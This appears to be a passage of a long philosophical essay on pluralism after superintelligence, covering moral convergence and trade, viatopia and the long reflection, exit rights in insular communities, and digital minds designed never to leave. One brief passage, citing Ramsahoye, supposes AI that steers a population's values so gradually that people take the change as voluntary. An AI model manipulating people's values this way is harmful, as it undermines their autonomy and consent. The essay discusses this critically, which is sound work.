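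Their survey covers only views on which any two outcomes can be compared on a single scale. Berlin denies that such a scale exists, so his followers can reject this part of the argument, though they might still agree that enslaving digital minds would ruin an otherwise excellent future.

Many other people will balk at the gambles. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, we should give it up for a 60% chance of that best future and a 40% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit this is hard to accept, but they think the easygoing alternatives have worse problems. Someone who is sure she would refuse the gamble could reasonably conclude that nobody has found the right formula yet.

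### Would people come to agree?

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers wanted to build them. In Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people would eventually find the correct moral view and act on it.

Much of what people now agree on is useful whatever their ultimate aims. A hedonist and a preference-satisfaction theorist, who thinks a life goes well if the person gets what she wants, will both want to cure malaria, because sick people feel bad and can't do what they want. Once everyone is healthy and rich, such shared projects run out. As the two gain more power, each will see less value in what the other makes. If they can design minds, for example, the hedonist may aim for uniform bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy, while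 the preference-satisfaction theorist may design minds that get everything they want but feel very little.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation against it after years of pressure from the United States government.

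AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, but people would choose their own advisers, as politicians do, and might tell them not to question certain beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that if there is an objective moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it, just as many people now believe they should give more to charity but don't. If there is no such truth, they say, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two hedonists could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

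Past moral progress offers some hope, since people have given up profitable practices they came to see as wrong. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the victims often led the campaigns to end them. Chickens can't campaign for themselves, and a manufacturer could design digital minds that never complain.

MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, including the one about trade, he now estimates 5% to 10%, according to Forethought.

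### Trade between moral views

People who find the right view may not need to convert everyone else if they can bargain with them. The EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. If Greg donates to an anti-poverty charity and Paul becomes a vegetarian in return, both think the world has improved.

Trade works best between people who want different things. Those who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, much as in *Stratified Utopia*. People can also share what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "hybrid goods". If one group values bliss and another wisdom, they could create beings who are blissful and wise, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted from the same resources.

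Trade works much less well between people whose aims are similar but incompatible. Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no ceremony would satisfy both. Either of them could more easily strike a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment. Carlsmith's utilitarians, who favour slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure, have the same problem as Annie and Bob. Trade therefore helps least with the fussy views that value resources without limit.

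Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless Bob, who does care about them, hands over some of his wealth. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats and the rest to do good. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of its potential. If bads weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing.

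Trade can't help if the people with the right view have nothing to offer. A dictator doesn't need to bargain, and a small ruling group may not include anyone who is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore count concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to a mostly great future. The danger of concentrated power is also the best reply to the case against free choice. Free people would probably miss a narrow target if they all ignored it, but when many people hold power, a minority who recognize the target can still trade for part of what matters. A single ruler has to find the target and want to hit it. So even someone who cares only about the best outcome has a reason to spread power widely, at least for now.

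### Viatopia and the long reflection

If nobody yet knows which future is best, perhaps society should aim to be in a good position to find out, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still get a good education. MacAskill calls such a position "viatopia" in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026). He rejects designing a perfect society in advance, because past utopias usually look dreadful to later generations. He also thinks it isn't enough to fix the most urgent problems one by one, because we couldn't use that approach to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

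His provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep a wide range of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He notes that Nozick's framework and the Archipelago could count as viatopias. His own similar proposal uses a variety of communities to search for the best one, and the best societies win out because people freely choose to join them.

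The long reflection, an earlier idea of MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, is one form viatopia could take. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, and then debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill once thought this might be worth spending many centuries on. He now thinks it might not take long, because AI could do so much of the thinking.

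Goldstein and Salib call these proposals "faint-hearted" liberalism because they sound liberal but could require illiberal rule. MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that wants to seize power and end democracy. Its coup has a 20% chance of success, and if it succeeds, the group will create a society worth 50% of the maximum. Keeping liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 0.2 × 50% = 10%, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia.

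This objection puts too much weight on the definition. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the 50% threshold is not special, and that a rise from 10% to 20% is as valuable as one from 45% to 55%. By that reasoning, they should prefer the certain 45%. The example does show that "aim for viatopia" is a poor slogan for people who might take it literally.

Goldstein and Salib's objection to the long reflection is more serious. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries. If people want to finish reflecting before the world changes that much, somebody has to stop the growth, perhaps by banning new AI and the settlement of space. Goldstein and Salib ask how a reflection that allows growth would differ from the debate liberal societies have been having for centuries. Society could instead ask an AI to do millions of years of thinking in an hour. But if most people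 reject its verdict, either someone forces them to obey, or the AI has to argue its case like everyone else and may persuade few of them.

A supporter of the long reflection can answer that it needs to prevent only a few irreversible acts, such as launching ships to claim distant galaxies. People could go on getting richer in the meantime. This is a much more modest proposal, but a single launch might be impossible to call back, so the ban would have to bind everyone until the reflection ended. Whoever enforced the ban would have enormous power, and so would whoever decided when the reflection was over. Voters could adopt the ban and keep the right to repeal it, which would make it as liberal as most laws, but they might then repeal it before the reflection was finished.

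### When the search is over

As long as nobody knows what is best, people who value choice as a means of finding out and people who value it for its own sake can agree on most things, but not all. Both will want to prevent dictatorship and protect unusual communities.

| Situation | If choice is a temporary means | If choice matters permanently |
|---|---|---|
| Anna wants to farm, and nobody can learn anything from one more farm | Send her to the pharmacy if she would be happier there | Let her farm |
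| An AI can predict how every way of life turns out | End the experiments that it predicts will fail | Let people try them anyway |
| Settlers want to claim a galaxy before the reflection ends | Stop them, because they may be wasting it | Stop them only if they would leave others too little choice |
| Nearly everyone agrees on the best future, but a few refuse | Override the few if the gain is large enough | Let them live as they wish |

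The settlers example shows that the disagreement can arise before the search is over. Someone who wants to keep humanity's options open may have to restrict what living people can do more than someone who thinks people should run their own lives would.

A reader who commented on MacAskill's essay proposes viatopia "all the way down". Society would never treat any answer as final, in case what looked like a grand vision was a narrow and pitiable end state. This would make the commitment to keeping alternatives open permanent rather than temporary, without assuming that choice is good in itself. But if people have found the best future, they lose part of it for as long as they keep the alternatives open.

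Respecting people's choices might reduce the value of the future only slightly, just as the Builders would lose little by leaving a reserve of galaxies for everyone else. Even if value is proportional to resources and dissenters waste a tenth of the universe, the rest can still produce 90% of the possible value, which MacAskill and Moorhouse would call "near-best". The loss is large when hardly anyone wants the best future, or when the dissenters use their share to make others suffer.

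## Who can really leave, and what must be imposed on everyone?

When a dissenting community harms people, they are often its own members. Defenders of a plural future usually answer that unhappy members can leave. Nozick's framework and the Archipelago both include an exit right for this reason, meaning a person's protected ability to leave a community and live elsewhere. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* presents exit as the liberal way to avoid deciding whose values are correct, since nobody can trap people in a utopia they are free to leave. But this works only for people who are able to use the right.

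### What it takes to leave

To leave her community, a woman has to know that other ways of life exist, have the means to reach one, find a community that will take her in, and be capable of wanting to go. A law that only forbids communities from physically stopping people who leave doesn't provide any of these.

*The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild, 2025) studies the Hasidic community in New York, a large and insular group of Orthodox Jews. The state has long let Hasidic schools give children, especially boys, very little secular education, so a man who leaves at twenty has to look for work with much less schooling in secular subjects than other applicants. When one parent leaves and the couple divorce, courts have awarded custody to the parent who stayed. They have also ordered children to remain in Hasidic schools and told the parent who left to keep the schools' religious rules at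 home. A mother who leaves may therefore have to give up her children or keep living by the rules she rejected.

Rothschild accepts that leaving will always involve some loss. No court can order a woman's old friends to keep inviting her to dinner. The right to leave can protect people only from losses severe enough to keep them from leaving, and it is hard to say which losses those are. A California court ruled on one such case in 2022, *Bixler v. Superior Court*. Former Scientologists had sued their church for harassing them after they reported alleged rapes to the police, and the church invoked "irrevocable" agreements to settle every dispute by Scientology arbitration. The court refused to enforce the agreements against people who had left the faith, much as Mill wanted courts to treat a contract of slavery as void.

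In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada denied a share of a Hutterite colony's property to members whom the colony had expelled. Hutterites own their property in common, so someone who leaves after working for a colony all her life may have to start again with nothing. But if everyone who left could take a share, a few departures might bankrupt the colony and leave nobody able to live that way.

Even a person who can afford to leave her community has nowhere to go if every other community excludes her, and her freedom to leave is then worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* discusses the right to exit alongside the right to exclude. The Crooked Timber essay *Thinking About Groups* (2017) imagines an association that shuns one family, along with any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is only using the ordinary freedom to avoid people, but the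 family can't escape the power they have as a group.

Distance would make this harder still. The latest news from a community 1,000 light years away is 1,000 years old, and the journey there would take at least another 1,000 years by the community's clocks. So a traveller would arrive at least 2,000 years after the events that attracted her.

### The Amish children

Children lack almost everything they would need to leave. They own little, can't live alone, and know mostly what adults tell them. Those adults are also still shaping what the children want.

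The best-known legal case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Two Old Order Amish fathers and one Conservative Amish Mennonite father kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each man $5. The Amish accept eight years of schooling because their children need to be able to read the Bible, farm and deal with outsiders. They object to high school because it encourages competition and worldly success at the age when children are preparing for adult baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish community.

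The Court ruled that the constitutional protection of religion prevented Wisconsin from forcing the fathers to send their children to high school. The state had argued that children who later left the Amish would be poorly prepared for life outside. The majority called this highly speculative and expected employers to welcome Amish skills and work habits. Rothschild concludes that the decision recognised a right to exit religion, since it treated the exemption as acceptable only if members could still leave. That reading is generous, because the majority mainly asked whether former Amish would become burdens on society, and a woman can support herself by farm work while leading a life she would never have chosen.

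Justice Byron White, who joined the majority, gave more weight to the children's options. He wrote that some of them might want to be ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that a state may legitimately prepare children for a life different from their parents'. He thought the case was close and said it would have been very different if the Amish had refused all schooling.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the majority had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. Frieda Yoder, 15, had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school, so Douglas accepted the result for her father. But nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy, and he wanted new hearings on their views. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nothing in the record suggested the children disagreed with them.

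It is better to ask children than not to. But a girl who has seen only one way of life may sincerely say she wants no other, so her answer doesn't show that she could leave. More schooling would help her more than a hearing would. If Hostetler was right, though, more schooling could also end Amish life for everyone, including children who would have chosen it.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* also gives little support to the new communities that a plural future would include. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on three centuries of Amish history, and said that a personal philosophy like Henry Thoreau's would not have qualified for an exemption. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court treated *Yoder* as a precedent for religious parents in general. Rothschild objects that the Court ignored the children's interest in being able to leave.

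### The right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* sets out and criticises his argument. A baby can't yet use some of the rights she will have as an adult, but other people can violate them in advance. For example, someone who cuts off an infant's legs violates her future right to walk down the street. Feinberg thought adults should hold such rights in trust until the child can exercise them, and that education should give her "as many open opportunities as possible".

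Millum shows that nobody could take this literally. Suppose a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter for free. If Graeme refuses, he permanently closes an option for her. Shamina also closes options for her son when she takes a better job in a city where his new school is adequate but has no music lessons. Neither parent seems to violate a child's rights. The example of the legs is misleading because the attack injures the infant now and destroys a whole capacity, whereas Shamina's son only misses some opportunities. Millum finds it plausible that children should have a reasonable range of options, but notes that this requires a separate argument about what is reasonable.

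Feinberg didn't always insist on keeping a child's future as open as possible. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, finds it puzzling that Feinberg sided with Justice White and accepted the result in *Yoder*. Feinberg thought two more years of school mattered little to the Amish children but might be crucial to the sect's survival. Bandman objects that a pupil who leaves after the eighth grade may never go back, and so may never reach college.

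Exit rights suggest one answer to Millum's question about what is reasonable. A child needs enough options to be able to leave when she grows up, but she doesn't need every option. She needs to be literate, have some useful skills, and know people who live differently. Her parents can still teach her their religion. Millum thinks parents would fail their children if they tried to pass on no values, but that brainwashing is wrong because it damages a child's ability to think for herself.

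### Kukathas and Okin

Adults also differ in how easily they can leave. Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, bases a free society on freedom of association. He argues that minority groups should get no special rights but may run themselves illiberally, and that members who dislike this may leave. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who values toleration because it serves individual autonomy and so would not tolerate a group that denied girls an education. Kukathas puts toleration first because it respects people's freedom to live by their consciences and keeps the peace.

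The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the women who most need to leave such groups are often the least able to. In some communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early, and grow up believing that their role is to obey. An 18-year-old wife with a baby and no qualifications has the same legal right to leave as her husband, who has a trade. Like the villager who can't afford to move, she may stay without consenting.

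In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat make a related objection from within Kukathas's theory. They share his aim of protecting conscience, but think that protecting it requires the capability to leave as well as a right not to be held by force. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) acknowledges that the scope of an exit right depends on the group, the society a person would enter, and her own status.

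Exit can even hurt the people who stay. Suppose 52 of a village's 100 adults want to let girls attend secondary school and 48 don't. If ten supporters get tired of waiting and move to the city before the vote, the proposal loses 48 to 42. A credible threat to leave might have won the supporters concessions, but only those who could afford to move could make that threat.

Outsiders who want to help can also misjudge what they see. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, Parekh describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination. Parekh also thinks it would be impractical and dangerous to make minorities reform before they can have group rights.

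Parekh is right that we can't tell from a practice alone whether a woman is free. But schooling and money of her own would help her leave whether or not outsiders understand what her clothes mean. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, adds that theorists have overlooked the state's part in making women and girls vulnerable, and so have missed some remedies. In the Hasidic custody cases, for example, judges could stop penalising parents who leave, which would require no change inside the community.

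### Minds made to stay

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) imagines states that manufacture people whose values match the state's from the start, so that nobody ever wants to leave and no guards are needed to keep them. Nozick ruled this out in his thought experiment, but real communities could do it unless somebody stopped them.

Suppose a monastery creates a digital mind called Otto, who loves monastic life and will never want another. Has it wronged him? Mianna Lotz notes in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* that people have invoked a child's open future against cloning and genetic engineering, but disagree about how these threaten it. Otto's case is harder than that of the infant who would have walked. Without his love of the monastery he might have been a different mind, or the monks might not have made him at all, so it isn't clear that anyone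 has lost an option. Most parents can't bring themselves to want to abandon their children either, and we don't usually think of them as prisoners.

Millum distinguishes preferences from capacities. Otto might love the monastery but still be able to think about other lives, and to change his mind if the abbot turned cruel. If the monks have instead made him unable to think of leaving, he will stay however badly they treat him. A rule could forbid makers to remove a mind's ability to reconsider. But clever designers might obey it and still give Otto a love of the monastery so strong that it always outweighs his reasons to leave, and no test could determine exactly when an attachment is too strong for him to be free to leave.

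A right to leave does even less for a being whose makers cause it to suffer, because the suffering starts before the being can leave. The owner of the hardware that a digital mind runs on can also refuse to transfer the mind. If the mind escapes by sending out a copy, the original may remain in pain.

The protection therefore has to come earlier, as a limit on what people may create. A ban on creating anyone who will ever suffer would rule out human children. A ban on creating lives so miserable they are worse than no life at all is much easier to defend. A more ambitious rule would forbid any suffering that the makers could easily have left out, but a community of ascetics would object that hardship is part of what makes a life good.

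### A minimum standard for everyone

These cases suggest some rules that would bind every community, whatever its members believed.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may hold an adult by force | Dissenters | People who want lifelong vows to be binding |
| Every child learns to read and meets outsiders | Those too young to choose | Parents who fear for their children's souls |
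| Leavers receive money and a place to live | Those without property | Communes that would have to pay, and towns that would have to admit them |
| Makers leave a mind able to reconsider | Created minds | Founders who want permanent loyalty |
| Nobody creates minds for lives of misery | Beings who can't consent or escape | Communities that would profit from them |

Critics can object that such a list imposes liberal values on everyone else. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* acknowledges that people dispute where preventing domination ends and imposing values begins, for example in religious education. The history of conquest gives people reason to be suspicious of imposed values. Ramsahoye mentions that the British East India Company banned sati, the burning of Hindu widows. But Indian reformers such as Rammohan Roy had campaigned for the ban, and a woman on a pyre can't move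 to another community, so the ban was justified even though the Company had no right to rule India.

A similar dispute has arisen over AI systems. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should hold every system to a fixed floor that includes accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let systems reflect different values only above it. They answer the objection that this floor is itself a product of one culture by arguing that it matches what people want when they reflect, and that developers can check it against something other than users' approval. This defence is convincing for accuracy, because a forecast can be checked against what happens, but no such check can show that a girl's chance to leave matters more than the survival of her community.

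The minimum standard therefore imposes values, but doing without one lets parents and elders impose theirs. The *Yoder* majority worried instead about the state's influence, arguing that requiring two more years of school would largely determine a child's religious future. The best argument for schooling is that an educated girl can still become an Amish farmer, while an uneducated one will find it much harder to become a physicist. But schooling can close off a way of life too, because a girl who loses her faith at school may be unable to get it back.

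Some illiberal communities also have their own reasons to accept exit rights. A church that hopes for converts needs other communities to let their members leave. A sect that wants no converts and expects only to lose members has no such reason, so somebody will have to make it comply.

### An authority nobody can leave

Guaranteeing everyone the right to leave their community requires an authority that can overrule any community. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that people could not leave this authority. Liberals already accept a similar authority in the state, but an unhappy citizen can sometimes emigrate, whereas an authority over all communities would leave her nowhere to go. It would also have to be stronger than the Builders, so it could become the kind of master that worried Pettit.

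Dividing the authority would reduce this danger. Kukathas prefers competing and overlapping jurisdictions to a hierarchy, and *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) recommends many centres of oversight for AI instead of a single chokepoint. Suppose a lone guardian has a 10% chance of becoming abusive during a century. With five such guardians and a three-vote requirement for any action, the chance that at least three become abusive is only about 0.9%. This assumes that they go wrong independently, but if all five rely on the same AI system, one fault could corrupt them together. Three guardians would also have to agree before anyone freed a prisoner.

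A narrow mandate also helps. The guardians might have the power to make sure people can leave a community, but not to decide how people live in it. Yet they can't know whether someone wants to leave a closed island unless they can go there and talk to her in private, and they can't find suffering digital minds without inspecting computers.

They would also have to decide whom to believe. In 2008, Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a polygamous sect's ranch after allegations of forced underage marriage. Some of the women said they didn't want to be rescued. Officials had to risk either abandoning victims or treating grown women as incompetent.

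### How diversity could disappear without force

Even if everyone can leave, there may eventually be nowhere different to go. Suppose a village farms by hand until it can't compete with its neighbours' cheap machine-grown grain, so the villagers buy machines too. Nobody has forced them, and each has made a sensible choice, but one way of life has gone. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, liberals wouldn't object if communities freely converged on the same values, but would object if competition effectively coerced them into it. In cases like the village's, it can be hard to tell which has happened.

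Differences in population growth can have the same effect. Suppose a community starts with 1% of the population and grows by 3% a year, while the rest of the population grows by 1%. The community will make up 99% of the population after about 470 years. If its members are digital minds whose numbers double every year, and the rest of the population stays the same size, this will take just over 13 years.

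Exit slows such growth but may not stop it. If couples in a strict sect have six children each and a third of the children leave, four remain for every two parents, so the sect still doubles each generation. The smaller communities can survive, since a village can keep its fields even as its share of the world's population falls almost to zero. But like the farmers in the valley, it will have few votes to defend its land.

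Persuasion could be harder to resist. Ramsahoye describes AI that steers a whole population's values so gradually that people experience the change as voluntary. Communities could defend themselves by blocking outside messages and visitors, but if they all did so completely, the world would be made up of closed societies that nobody could leave. Ramsahoye hopes for borders that let people and ideas through, and for cultures strong enough to survive the contact. A community might let its members out while filtering what comes in, but the filter would hide the alternatives from them, as the firewalls in *Stratified Utopia* do.

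Ramsahoye counts "perpetual pluralism" as a lesser catastrophe. Under it, societies would go on differing for ever without selecting the morally better ones.

### Can a guarantee of choice be permanent?

Suppose a constitution guarantees exit rights for all time, and a thousand years later everyone alive wants to abolish them but can't. The founders' liberal rules have then become a form of lock-in, because they protect choice by denying later generations the choice to abolish those rights.

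Later generations could have been allowed to repeal the guarantee of exit rights, but a generation that abolished those rights might also abolish the means of restoring them. If the chance of this is 1% per century, exit rights have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 50,000. A repealable guarantee is therefore also likely to end in lock-in, which would probably be much worse than permanently guaranteeing exit rights.

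A natural compromise is to forbid only what later people couldn't undo, though this would still allow permanent harm to individuals. Voters could suspend exit rights for ten years, for instance, but couldn't prevent their successors from restoring them. A girl of 15 might be a wife and mother by the time the border reopened, with no realistic chance of leaving.

Ordinary life also includes irreversible acts, such as having children, cutting down ancient forests and letting languages die. Refusing to act can be irreversible too, since distant galaxies will pass out of reach if nobody sets out for them. A workable rule would have to single out acts that take away other people's power to choose, such as seizing every habitable planet or creating a population unable to reconsider its loyalties. Deciding which acts do this requires judging which choices matter.

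The compromise also needs its ban on irreversible acts to be permanent, because voters who could repeal the ban could then close the borders. A permanent ban denies every generation the option of binding all its successors. People who value choice have good reason to accept this, since each generation loses only that option. But someone who is certain of having found the best future wants that option.

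The founders could soften the rule by allowing repeal after three votes held fifty years apart. No single generation could then end exit rights in a moment of enthusiasm, but a lasting change of mind would eventually prevail. People born after the third vote would still have had no say in the repeal.
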